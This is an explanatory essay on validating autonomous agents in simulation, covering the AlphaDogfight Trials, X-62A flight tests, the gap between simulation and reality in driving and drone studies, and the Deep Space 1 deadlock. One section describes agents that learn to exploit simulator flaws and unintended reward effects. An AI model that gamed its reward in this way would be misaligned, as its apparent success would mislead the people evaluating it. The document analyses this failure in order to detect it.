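Zhang and colleagues warn that the choice of reward can change an agent's behaviour drastically and often unexpectedly. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an attack has a 60 per cent chance of destroying the missile site and a 40 per cent chance of losing one aircraft. If the agent gets 10 points for the site and loses 1 point for the aircraft, attacking earns an average of 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 points. If it loses 20 points for the aircraft instead, attacking earns an average of 6 − 8 = −2 points, and the agent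 does better by staying at home. The best tactic changes even though the aircraft and missiles are the same, so a planner has to decide how much an aircraft is worth before a simulator can rank the tactics.

The researchers had to rely on simulation because air forces have flown very few missions against air defences by the standards of machine learning data, and virtually all of them succeeded. This also makes the simulator hard to check, since records of successful missions contain little information about why missions fail.

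Zhang and colleagues recommend balancing the simulator's speed against its accuracy. A fast, crude simulator lets an agent practise more, but the agent may only perfect a plan that works in the simulator and fails in the real world. The researchers couldn't say how much computing a realistic case with dozens of aircraft and dozens of missile sites would need.

A rehearsal should also test a learned tactic against a strong alternative, because an agent that beats a few hand-written rules might still lose to an ordinary route-finding program. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* compares AI planning with older mathematical methods from operations research, and discusses routing a group of aircraft into enemy airspace.

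### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In the other project, DARPA used a public contest to find out whether learned agents could fly a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the competition for eight teams.

In the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams' agents fought opponents written by the laboratory. These ranged in difficulty from one that flew straight ahead at a fixed speed to a learned agent that had trained against earlier versions of itself. The final trial took place over three days in August 2020. The agents fought the laboratory's opponents on the first day and each other on the second, and the best four advanced to a knockout round. Heron Systems, a company with about 30 employees, beat Lockheed Martin by 16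 kills to 4 in the last match.

Heron's agent then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who wore a virtual reality headset. He had recently graduated from the US Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course and had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The agent won all five fights. Banger survived longer with each fight but never hit the agent's aircraft.

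Five wins are a small sample. By the zero-failure formula used for the harbour survey, they are compatible with an agent that loses up to 45 per cent of its fights. The fights also weren't independent, because Banger was learning as he went. However, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0. This makes luck a less likely explanation for Heron's win, but it doesn't show how much of either win was due to skill and how much to the conditions the agents shared.

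Pope and colleagues describe those conditions in detail:

- **Information:** the simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and orientation of its opponent, with no sensor noise.
- **Gun:** the simulator didn't model bullets. An aircraft took damage whenever it was inside a two-degree cone that extended from the other aircraft's nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − d)/2,500.
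- **Ending:** a fight ended when gun damage destroyed an aircraft, when one descended below 1,000 feet, or after 300 seconds. The paper doesn't list a mid-air collision among the possible endings.

These conditions suited software that can aim very precisely. Two jets approaching head-on at 400 knots each cross the gun's entire range in less than two seconds. An agent in the simulator could adjust its controls 50 times a second, although a Heron engineer told Aviation Today (2020) that the winning agent did so only about ten times a second, to fly more smoothly. An Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event described the winning agent's aim as "superhuman" but cautioned that the simulation was far from real F-16 combat.

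The laboratory tried to make the match fair. Banger's headset displayed information intended to match what the agent received, including the opponent's range and closing speed. But a person has to read a display while flying, and fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality. Even DARPA's programme manager limited his claim, saying in *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) that the AI consistently beat a human pilot "in this limited environment".

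### How an agent learns a simulator's flaws

An agent can win by using something that is true only in the simulator. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the agent having any notion of cheating, because the learning algorithm reinforces whatever raises the reward and has no information about which features of the simulation match the real world.

*Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment that uses a simple model of aircraft motion so that agents can practise quickly. The simulator leaves out gravity and air pressure, and imitates an aircraft's physical limits by capping its acceleration and rate of turn. These simplifications probably did little harm in the paper's own experiment, because the agent only had to hold its place beside an aircraft that flew straight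 and level.

Suppose a team used the same model to train an agent for dogfights, and the agent happened to climb steeply while chasing an opponent. A real aircraft would lose speed, but the simulated one may not. If it doesn't, the agent catches the opponent and earns a reward, and the algorithm makes steep climbs more likely. After thousands of fights, the agent's tactics depend on climbing without losing speed. It will then beat a conventional agent in the same simulator, and more paired runs will only make the team more confident in the wrong answer because every run has the same flaw.

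In the AlphaDogfight final, an agent gained from a missing constraint. Air Force training rules forbid F-16 pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit the angle from which they may fire the gun. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agent didn't have to follow these rules and exploited the habits its human opponent had formed under them. The simulator worked as its designers intended, but the contest compared an agent without those rules to a pilot who had obeyed them for years and at first followed them in the simulator too.

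Reward design can also cause trouble even when the simulator is accurate. The AlphaDogfight simulator rewarded only damage, which an untrained agent may never cause. Many developers therefore add smaller rewards for useful steps, such as getting behind the opponent. DeMay and colleagues warn that these rewards can encourage unintended behaviour and that they limit the agent's chances of finding a better tactic than the one its developers had in mind. They preferred to start their agents on easier versions of the task and make it harder in stages. Lockheed Martin's team did add such rewards, based on expert knowledge, and came second.

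### A second simulator, a better opponent and an expert

The most direct remedy is to test the tactic in a second simulator built by other people. An agent that relies on climbing without gravity will lose its advantage in a simulator that includes it. Strand and colleagues designed their system so that users can replace its simulator, and they hope that agents exposed to several simulators will be more robust. The second simulator could be slower and more detailed, like the US military's Joint Simulation Environment, because it only has to test the finished agent.

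The two simulators have to be independent in the parts that affect the result. The AlphaDogfight simulator took its flight physics from JSBSim, a free program. If a second simulator also used JSBSim, any error in its model of the F-16 would appear in both, and a tactic that passed the first test because of that error could pass the second for the same reason.

Moving an agent from a learning environment to a military simulator is still a challenge, according to Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), who call for common standards in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*. They also cite an earlier survey's argument that realistic scenarios and simulations matter more to progress than elaborate neural networks. In a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Greco (2026) introduces a common test environment because differences between research set-ups make it hard to compare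 learned agents fairly. Developers first try ideas in toy models and then validate them with realistic physics.

A tactic may also work only because the simulated opponent always makes the same mistake, such as turning left when attacked from behind. An opponent that adapts can expose this weakness. The Johns Hopkins laboratory used self-play, in which each new version of an agent trained against a library of earlier versions. Once the new version won often enough, it joined the library. The software usually picked opponents of similar skill, but it kept some variety so that the agent wouldn't learn to beat only one of them.

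Self-play doesn't correct the simulator's errors, because both sides fly in the same simulator. If climbing takes no energy there, both will learn to climb, and the winner may be the agent that best exploits the flaw. The opponents also all descend from one agent, so they may share a blind spot that an outsider would notice at once. The AlphaDogfight teams reduced this risk somewhat by also fighting each other's agents.

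Experts can sometimes recognise a flaw from a single replay. A pilot who watches an aircraft climb steeply without slowing down will know something is wrong. But experts can also reject a good tactic because it differs from what they usually do, and they may miss a subtle error in a manoeuvre that looks normal. Their review works best when they have to name the physical effect they think is missing from the simulation, because the team can then add it and rerun the same scenarios.

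### Discovery or artefact?

Heron's agent often won by flying straight at its opponent and firing as the two aircraft closed. Pilots usually try to get behind the other aircraft instead. The attack could be a real discovery, or it could work only because of the simulator.

The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which entered one of the other teams, favours the first view. It describes the head-on attack as difficult to execute and not typical of fighter pilots, and Squires, a team member, regards the attack as evidence of what the agent had learned on its own. This view is reasonable because an agent without human habits can try things that people have stopped considering. Gorton and colleagues also see potential for developing tactics with agents that explore with few restrictions.

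The case for an artefact is at least as strong. A head-on attack requires very precise aim for a very short time, and the simulator gave the agent perfect information and didn't model bullets. If it also ignored collisions, the agent could fly at its opponent without the risk that makes real pilots turn away. But the part of the agent's advantage that came from the training rules might survive in a real war, because the Air Force wrote those rules for practice fights and an enemy wouldn't have to obey them.

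A team could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time and repeating the same fights with the same seeds. It might first add realistic errors to the agent's information about the opponent's position. At 1,000 feet, the gun's cone extends only about 17 feet to either side of its centre line, so a 20-foot error could make the agent miss even if it aims accurately at the position it was given. The team could then delay the information, model the flight of the bullets, and end the fight for both sides if the aircraft collide. If the attack stops working after one of these changes, the team knows that it depended on the condition that changed.

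But an agent can also fail after such a change because it has never practised with noisy data. The team should therefore train a new agent from scratch under the more realistic conditions, preferably in an independent simulator. If the new agent also learns to attack head-on, the tactic probably has merit. If it chases opponents from behind instead, the head-on attack was probably an artefact.

Human pilots could try the attack in the simulator too. If they start winning with it, its value doesn't depend on superhuman aim. If they can't make it work, it might still be a good tactic for software, provided a real aircraft's sensors and gun are accurate enough.

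The team should also train an opponent to defeat the attack. Banger lasted longest in the fifth fight, when he manoeuvred aggressively out of the plane of the fight to get past the early head-on passes. He had found a partial answer after only four defeats, so an opponent with thousands of practice fights might find a complete one. The attack would then still be a real discovery, but it would work only until the other side had seen it.

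Even a tactic that passes all these tests has succeeded only in simulation, where a programmer has to include gravity and the risk of collision. Learned agents have since flown unfamiliar manoeuvres in a real aircraft, the X-62A.

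## How well does behaviour in simulation predict behaviour in flight?

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between an agent's behaviour or results in simulation and in the real world. It leads to two kinds of wrong verdict. If the simulated world is easier than the real one, the agent passes in rehearsal and fails on the mission. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls this false confidence. If the simulated world is harder, the rehearsal produces false alarms, and engineers spend time on failures that would never happen outside the simulator. The distance δ in the harbour calculations expresses the gap as one number, but a team that wants to reduce the gap also has to know which part of the simulator is wrong.

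### Where the gap comes from

Vehicle dynamics, the way a vehicle moves in response to a command, are an obvious source of mismatch between simulation and reality. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, sent identical steering commands to a small electric car and to its simulated copy. On average, the real car turned left in a circle of 1.79 metres radius and right in one of 1.14 metres. The simulated car's circles were too small, by 0.81 metres to the left but only 0.16 metres to the right. The researchers suspect that the simulator's calibration relied on right turns.

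Sensors are harder to imitate. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies that test self-driving systems, reports that lighting, shadows and the behaviour of the sensors themselves are costly or difficult to reproduce. Timing can also differ. The simulator used in *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) left out the short delay before a real car's steering and motor react to each command.

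The environment includes everything from floor friction to the weather. Stocco and colleagues mention friction and battery voltage because both change how a car responds to the throttle. For drones, *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) adds unexpected obstructions and sudden crowds. Simulators rarely include either, and agents that did well in simulation have collided or got stuck in real tests.

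The behaviour of others is probably the hardest part of a simulation to get right, because people react to the agent and learn from it. The F-16 pilot in the AlphaDogfight final changed his tactics within five fights. A simulated opponent will adapt like this only if its designers have built it to learn.

### Paths, verdicts and rates

Engineers can measure the gap between simulation and flight by recreating a real flight in the simulator and comparing the two paths, as Brutzman planned to do with his underwater vehicle. Feeding the recorded commands to the simulated vehicle tests only the vehicle model. Letting the agent fly again in the simulator tests everything at once, because a small error in one step changes what the agent senses in the next. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) mentions a tool called Surrealist that replicates real drone flights in simulation and then generates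 harder variants of them.

The *Fréchet distance* is a common measure of the difference between two paths. It is the length of the shortest lead that would let a person walk the whole of one path while a dog walks the whole of the other, if each can change speed or stop but neither can turn back. It takes account of the order in which the vehicle visited each place, unlike a simple comparison of shapes.

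Engineers can also run each scenario both in simulation and in reality, and count how often the agent passes in one and fails in the other. Or they can compare the overall failure rates, which are the easiest results to match by chance. If the agent fails 10 of 100 scenarios in simulation and a different 10 in reality, the rates match even though the simulator predicted none of the real failures.

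In an experiment by Stocco and colleagues, three neural networks drove a 1:16 scale car and its simulated copy round the same track while software corrupted the camera images with blur, noise, weather effects and similar disturbances. Across 285 pairs of tests, the simulated car left the road in 69 per cent and the real car in 72 per cent. Those two figures alone make the simulator look excellent, but they don't show whether both cars failed in the same tests.

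The researchers then compared the tests one by one, scoring each run by how badly and how early it went wrong. The scores matched in only 58 per cent of the pairs. The real car did worse in 27 per cent and the simulated car in 15 per cent. The score is strict, since two runs that go off the track in different places don't match. But the verdicts differed too, with the real car failing 25 of 86 tests that the simulated car passed.

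On uncorrupted images, the distributions of the networks' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between simulation and the physical world, yet the cars followed different paths. Stocco and colleagues point out that if they had checked only the commands, they would have wrongly concluded that results transfer well.

Although the simulator understated the effect of blur, it exaggerated the effect of images altered on purpose to mislead the networks. The simulated car did worse in 16 of 36 pairs, and the real car did worse in none. The likely reason is that noise in real images partly disrupts the alterations.

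Each network processed the same image repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and the spread of its answers served as a measure of uncertainty. About half of the 86 tests passed in simulation had above-median uncertainty, and that half contained 21 of the 25 failures on the real vehicle. A rehearsal team with little time on the real vehicle could start with the high-uncertainty tests.

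### A closer path with a worse verdict

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco ran the same driving tests in four ways. The first was entirely simulated. In the second, a real car drove on a real floor, but its software received simulated sensor data. In the third, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with simulated obstacles drawn into it. The fourth was entirely real. The small car's agent used a lidar to find obstacles and a conventional planner to steer round them. These are the results for the harder of two layouts, with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it:

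| Set-up | Average distance from the real path | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely simulated | 1.37 m | 0 of 8 |
| Real car, simulated sensor data | 1.49 m | 2 of 8 |
| Real car, mixed reality | 0.84 m | 4 of 8 |
| Entirely real | – | 4 of 8 |

The full simulation predicted the car's path slightly better than the real car with simulated sensor data did, but it was the worst of the three at predicting whether the car would pass or fail. It showed no failures in a test that the real car failed half the time.

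This can happen because a path distance doesn't account for where the obstacles are. Suppose the harbour survey vehicle really passes three metres outside the net zone. One simulator puts its track ten metres too far from the nets, and another puts it four metres too close. The second simulator's path is more accurate, but it wrongly predicts a breach.

With only eight runs each, a split as uneven as four failures to none would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if the real and simulated cars had the same true failure rate. But the researchers also found the cause, which makes the result more convincing. When they bypassed the lidar software and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, both cars passed all eight runs, and the distance between their paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The simulator had modelled the car's motion well enough for this task, but its simulated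 lidar performed better than the real one.

Simulation gave both kinds of wrong verdict on a second agent, a neural network that steered directly from camera images. On the same layout, the agent failed all five simulated runs and passed all five real ones. In a different room, it passed all three simulated runs and failed all three real ones, probably because the simulated images did not show how different the room looked. No correction factor, such as doubling the simulated failure rate, could fix both results. Mixed reality gave the right verdict in every run of both tests.

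These were small cars moving slowly indoors, so the results don't establish what a full-sized vehicle would do. Larger-scale evidence of this kind is scarce. In their survey of 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in automated driving, Lambertenghi and colleagues counted 107 that compared sensor data or perception and 96 that compared driving behaviour, such as speed or path. Only 34 reported safety outcomes, and eight reported how often tests passed or failed or how often a person had to take over. A rehearsal team needs to decide whether an agent passes or fails, and most of this research bears on that only indirectly.

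### Six drone faults outdoors

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) checked failures found in simulation against real flights of Drone Response, a full drone system for search and rescue. An automated tool ran 11,160 simulated flights, switching flight modes at awkward moments, changing the timing and adding wind or sensor noise. The researchers grouped the failed runs and removed three false alarms, which left eight faults. They tested six of these on a real six-rotor drone. They left out one because they couldn't control GPS conditions outdoors and another because it might have caused a crash.

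Four of the six faults appeared in flight. In one, the drone switched rapidly between landing and following the mission, and the pilot had to intervene to save the drone. The simulation was worth running because the developers had found only one of the faults the tool found in 18 months of ordinary work, which included thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

The other two faults involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone should not cross. In simulation, the drone ignored a pilot's request for control after crossing the boundary, but the real drone obeyed. The researchers suspect the simulated geofence had low fidelity, though they noticed that the real one also behaved inconsistently and often triggered earlier than expected.

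The four-out-of-six result measures only false alarms. The researchers flew the scenarios that had failed in simulation, not a sample of those that had passed, so the result doesn't show how many real faults the simulator missed. A team that wants to measure false confidence also has to fly some scenarios that passed in simulation.

### Dogfights in the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, it became the first full-sized fighter to carry agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which had also run the AlphaDogfight Trials. Three companies and the Johns Hopkins laboratory each supplied software. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based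 results".

In its announcement, DARPA didn't say what the differences were or how large. They could have been a slightly wider turn or a different choice of manoeuvre, and only a change of manoeuvre would affect which tactic looks best. The adversaries and weapons were still simulated, so the flights tested whether the agents could control a real aircraft, with its dynamics and delays, but not whether the simulated enemy behaved like a real one.

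DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 ACE test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers retrained the agents daily, updated the flight control laws overnight and flew the updated software the next morning. By the end they had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

This is a sensible way to develop an agent, but it means that the 21 flights did not all test the same agent. If the team adjusted the agents after each surprise, the later flights should also match the simulation more closely than an untested agent's first flight would.

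The engineers could work at this speed because the aircraft's safety didn't depend on the agent. The X-62A's system of "safety trips", which engineers had proven in the late 1990s and left unchanged, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. He rated every test as no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that a separate Air Force programme used the same protection to fly updated agents within hours.

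In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents flew acceptably within the limits, but it doesn't show how often an automatic trip ended a test.

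The Washington Times (2024) notes that neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said whether the human or the machine won in flight, so nobody outside the programme can check whether the 5–0 win in simulation predicted anything about a real fight.

These flights also left a large part of the gap between simulation and flight untested. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A had no real-world sensors in the loop and had not faced an uncooperative opponent. As in the AlphaDogfight simulator, the agents didn't have to get their information from a radar or camera.

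The Test Pilot School began to close this part of the gap in April 2026 with the HAVE HEAT campaign. An infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to an agent, which steered the X-62A into position to intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The company built the sensor and the agents, and its release doesn't include the number of failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. A parallel campaign, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested improved safety rules that stop an agent from exceeding user-set limits, according to Aerospace Testing International.

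### From simple simulation to a simulated missile

In Have Remy, a 2025 project, the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin directly studied how well an agent's behaviour carries over from simulation to flight. The agent's task was to evade a missile. Lockheed Martin disclosed the project in February 2026, and participants later described it to Aerospace America.

The company first built dozens of agents and trained them in a simple simulator that randomly changed the conditions between runs. Training took hours and covered billions of simulated missions, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). The best agents moved on to a medium-fidelity simulator and then a high-fidelity one, where student test pilots sat in the cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in the air.

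At least five agents reached the final stage, which consisted of about half a dozen flights in the autumn of 2025. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the real aircraft against a simulated missile. The run ended when the agent escaped the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit, after which the crew took back control. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points (separate planned trials) within the flights.

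Most of the manoeuvres, such as weaving or rolling upside down and pulling, looked familiar, but some did not. James Wang, a flight test engineer on board, recalled an agent that needed to turn left. A pilot would normally bank left and pull back on the stick. The agent banked right and pushed the stick forward, which lifted the crew out of their seats, and the outside turn became a dive.

If the agent had made the same manoeuvre in the high-fidelity simulator, then the simulator predicted its behaviour correctly, however odd it looked to a pilot. If it had banked left in the simulator, the prediction was wrong, probably because the real aircraft's motion or timing led the agent to choose differently. Wang's account doesn't settle which happened, but comparing the simulator and flight traces would.

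The participants judged success by whether the training method enabled the agents to handle the move from simulation to a real aircraft. They didn't require the agents to avoid every missile, since some scenarios made escape impossible. Wang, the fighter pilot Young Wu and the Lockheed Martin manager Matthew Beard all agreed that the method succeeded, and the company calls the transfer "robust".

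All three worked on the project, and the published accounts give no distances between simulated and real paths and no comparison of hit rates. The students gave feedback on monitoring software that assessed how closely an agent in flight reproduced its simulated performance, so the team had the means to produce such figures. Until somebody publishes them, the claim of "robust transfer" rests on experienced people having watched the flights and recognised the behaviour. That is some evidence, but it wouldn't distinguish an agent that escapes 80 per cent of missiles both in simulation and in flight from one that escapes 80 per cent in simulation and 60 per cent in flight.

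The missile was also simulated, both on the ground and in the air. If it turned less tightly than a real missile, the ground and flight results would be wrong in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

Lockheed Martin's engineers also recreated the agents' real behaviour in simulation, corrected the software and sent updates to the aircraft within hours. Recreating a flight is useful for finding faults, but it is a weaker test of the simulator, because engineers may have adjusted the simulator until it matched that flight. A fair test would compare the simulator's predictions with a flight they haven't yet used. The Aviationist noted that the company's release did not make clear whether the project repeatedly alternated between flying and retraining or went from training to flight only once, which affects how many of the 100 test points belong to the same version of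 an agent.

### Training across many kinds of physics

The random changes in Have Remy's first simulator are an example of domain randomisation. For each training run, engineers pick new random values for properties such as an aircraft's drag or the delay in its controls, instead of trying to find the exact figures. An agent that trains with only one value can come to depend on it, like the imagined dogfighting agent that climbed without losing speed. If the values keep changing, that habit earns a reward in some runs and a penalty in others, so the agent does better to learn behaviour that works across the range. Wang hoped the real aircraft would fall within the range of conditions the agents had trained on.

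The method fails if the real aircraft lies outside the simulated range. If the simulated control delay varies between 50 and 150 milliseconds and the real delay is 250, the agent has never practised with a delay that long.

Widening every range may make the agent too cautious. If it can't tell from its readings whether it is flying the sluggish aircraft or the lively one, it has to behave acceptably in both. It can avoid this compromise by working out during the flight how the aircraft is responding, which may be what Wang meant when he said the agents must learn to adapt. But doing so takes time, and missile evasion lasts only seconds.

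A mistake in the form of the model is a more serious problem than a mistake in its numbers, because engineers can't randomise an effect that isn't in the simulator. The small car that turned more widely to the left is an example. If engineers drew a random steering strength for each run but applied it equally in both directions, they could train an agent on a million different cars and every one would be symmetrical, unlike the real car. *Computing on the Fly* (2026) gives a similar explanation for drone models trained only in simulation, which often fail badly when the simulator leaves out wind turbulence, motor delay or sensor noise.

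Domain randomisation makes an agent more robust without making the simulator more accurate, so its success in training doesn't reduce the need to check the rehearsal's predictions against real flights.

### A wrong turn and a map of reliability

An agent can surprise its operators on a much simpler task than missile evasion. Greg Search, an Air Force test pilot and the first to operate the service's new YFQ-42A uncrewed combat aircraft, describes such a case in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026). On the first live flight of the autonomy software in an aircraft of this class, the agent had to hold an altitude and a speed, stay inside an area on the map, and work out for itself which way to turn. It made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, and he ordered it onto a heading that the team had planned in advance, to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision.

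He doesn't say whether simulation had shown the same turn. He is concerned with what an operator should conclude from the turn. With ordinary software, an unexpected action is presumably a malfunction. But an agent that looks for its own solutions may do something unexpected and right, and the operator has only moments to decide whether the action is right or a malfunction.

Search proposes that simulators supply a "heatmap" of reliability, showing how likely the agent is to perform a given task correctly under given conditions. The tasks should reflect what is hard for the agent, not for a person. An agent trained to support ground troops within a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission in a rectangle than to the same mission in an irregular area. The map would also need to account for how often the operator can give commands, because a pilot busy with an intercept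 may manage only one every five minutes.

This is a better use of simulation than giving the whole aircraft a single pass or fail, and operators could see at a glance where to be suspicious. But the simulator's errors would carry over into the map and affect some parts more than others. For Drone Response, a map made only from simulated runs would have marked handing control back to the pilot after a geofence breach as dangerous, although the real drone did it without trouble. Search recognises part of this problem and recommends that operators compare the quality of sensor data in training with that in live missions. It would also help to mark which squares of the map are based on real flights and which on simulation alone.

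Tests that mix real and simulated aircraft can fill in some of those squares. In a Navy test on 11 December 2025, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two BQM-177As, uncrewed jets that normally serve as practice targets. A virtual F/A-18 ordered them to defend patrol areas against two simulated intruders. The U.S. Navy's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* reports that the aircraft responded as their orders required. An earlier flight in August had checked the basic control laws.

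The two BQM-177As had to deal with real wind, engines and delays, and with each other. The intruders did only what their program allowed, and the agents didn't have to find them with a real sensor. The demonstration is therefore much better evidence of how the agents fly and coordinate than of how they would fare against a pilot trying to deceive them.

### One excellent simulator or several cheap ones?

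When simulation and flight differ, the natural response is to build a more accurate simulator. The drone researchers are right to want a better geofence model, for example, because two of their six field tests contradicted the existing one, and varying the simulated wind or timing would not have corrected it.

But accuracy is expensive, and much of it may be wasted. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* point out that a simulator good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing a camera. With the small lidar-guided car, for example, the existing simulator gave the correct result in every run once the planner received true obstacle positions. Paying for a more detailed tyre model would not have helped with the four real failures. *Computing on the Fly* likewise asks researchers to work out which discrepancies affect safety and which affect only performance, not just to raise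 fidelity everywhere.

The alternative is to use several simpler simulators with different weaknesses. Stocco and colleagues recommend such a set of redundant digital twins. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as a real defect if the driving system fails the same scenario in three simulators, and as an artefact of the simulation if it fails in only one or two.

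The rule should reduce false alarms, but it can also miss real faults. Suppose only one of three harbour simulators includes the cross-tide at the bend, and the survey vehicle enters the nets in that one but passes in the other two. The rule would dismiss the only correct warning. Even passing in all three wouldn't prove the vehicle safe, since all three could simulate an unrealistically perfect lidar. It is better for a team about to launch to treat a disagreement between simulators as unresolved than to accept the majority result.

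Have Remy combined the two approaches. It produced its agents in fast, varied simulation, then tested the best few in a slower, more accurate simulator. The same order makes sense for rehearsal, provided the team measures which inaccuracies change the result and adds accuracy there. The team can replace one simulated part at a time with the real thing or with recorded data, as Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco did with the obstacle positions, and see whether a pass becomes a failure. A scenario that still gets different results in two simulators is the one to try on the real vehicle, with a safety pilot or an equivalent limit in place.

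## Which errors have passed through rehearsal, and why?

A disagreement between two simulators gives a team a reason to look more closely, but some faults give no such warning. Extensively ground-tested software went wrong during the missions of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, Boeing's Starliner capsule and a Japanese Moon lander. A fourth case, the crash of an uncrewed American aircraft in April 2026, is harder to judge because nobody has published what its makers had simulated.

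### A deadlock on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA handed control of Deep Space 1, a probe that had left Earth seven months earlier, to an agent called Remote Agent. It received goals, such as photographing certain asteroids for navigation, and worked out the commands itself. A planner drew up schedules, an executive carried them out by running several tasks at once, and a third component diagnosed faults.

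Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe how the team tested it. The most realistic equipment couldn't run faster than real time, and other engineers needed it too. On one such test bench, the team could manage only ten tests in four weeks. It therefore ran most of its tests on simpler equipment:

| Equipment | What it included | Fastest speed | What the team ran |
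|---|---|---|---|
| "Babybeds" and "radbed" | ordinary or flight processors, the team's own simulators | 7 times real time | hundreds of variations |
| "Papabed" | flight processor, the probe project's simulators | real time | the six likeliest or most serious faults |
| "Hotbench" and main testbed | flight computers, some spare flight hardware | real time | the mission as planned, plus safety checks |

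The team also held two dress rehearsals with mission control. In the second, the agent ran its entire two-day mission on the hotbench, a thorough test by the standards of most projects.

Remote Agent took control of the probe on the morning of 17 May. Over the next 20 hours it photographed asteroids, dealt with a simulated camera fault and started the ion engine. Then it failed to switch the engine off on time because its executive had stopped, although the rest of the agent and the spacecraft were working normally.

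Two of the executive's tasks, A and B, were each waiting for a signal from the other. Task A was meant to sleep until B signalled. So that it wouldn't sleep through a signal that had already arrived, it first checked a counter that increased with every signal. The deadlock required this sequence:

1. A checks the counter, finds no new signal and is about to go to sleep.
2. At that instant the computer switches to B. B sends its signal, which raises the counter and wakes any task that is sleeping. A isn't asleep yet, so the signal doesn't affect it.
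3. B goes to sleep until A signals back.
4. The computer returns to A, which carries on from where it stopped and goes to sleep.

Neither task can now wake the other. A critical section, a stretch of code during which the computer may not switch tasks, would have prevented this, but the programmers had left it out.

The interval between the check and the sleep is so short that the deadlock had never occurred in thousands of trials on the ground. But by the zero-failure formula, even 3,000 clean trials only support an upper bound of 0.1 per cent per trial. If the agent ran this code a hypothetical 500 times during a mission, a risk of 0.1 per cent each time would give a 39 per cent chance of at least one deadlock. The ground trials also weren't a fair sample of conditions in space, because when a computer switches tasks depends on everything else it is doing, and that differs between a test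 bench and a spacecraft.

### The same fault two years earlier

Some NASA researchers had seen this fault before. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they examined part of the executive in April and May 1997 with a model checker called SPIN. A model checker takes a simplified model of a program and works through every order in which its tasks can run, so finding a fault doesn't depend on the program happening to switch tasks at the wrong moment.

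The researchers took about 12 person-weeks to turn some 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model. SPIN then searched each version, with up to 200,000 states, in at most 20 seconds. It found five errors, four of which arose because tasks interleaved in unexpected ways. In one of the four, which had the same form as the later deadlock, a task checked a counter and then went to sleep, with nothing to stop a signal from arriving in between. The researchers recommended a critical section to prevent this.

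The fault that stopped the executive in 1999 was in a different part of its code, which programmers had written after the analysis ended. Nobody analyzed the new code, because the researchers' task was only to evaluate the method and they lacked the resources to check the whole executive. But once they knew the pattern, a programmer could easily have searched the new code for every place where a task checks a counter and then sleeps.

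After the failure, Havelund and colleagues tested how quickly they could find the fault without help from the people who had diagnosed it. On Friday, half the group began reading the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The other half received those lines on Saturday, without being told where the suspected bug was, and built a model. By Sunday morning, the model checker had reported the deadlock.

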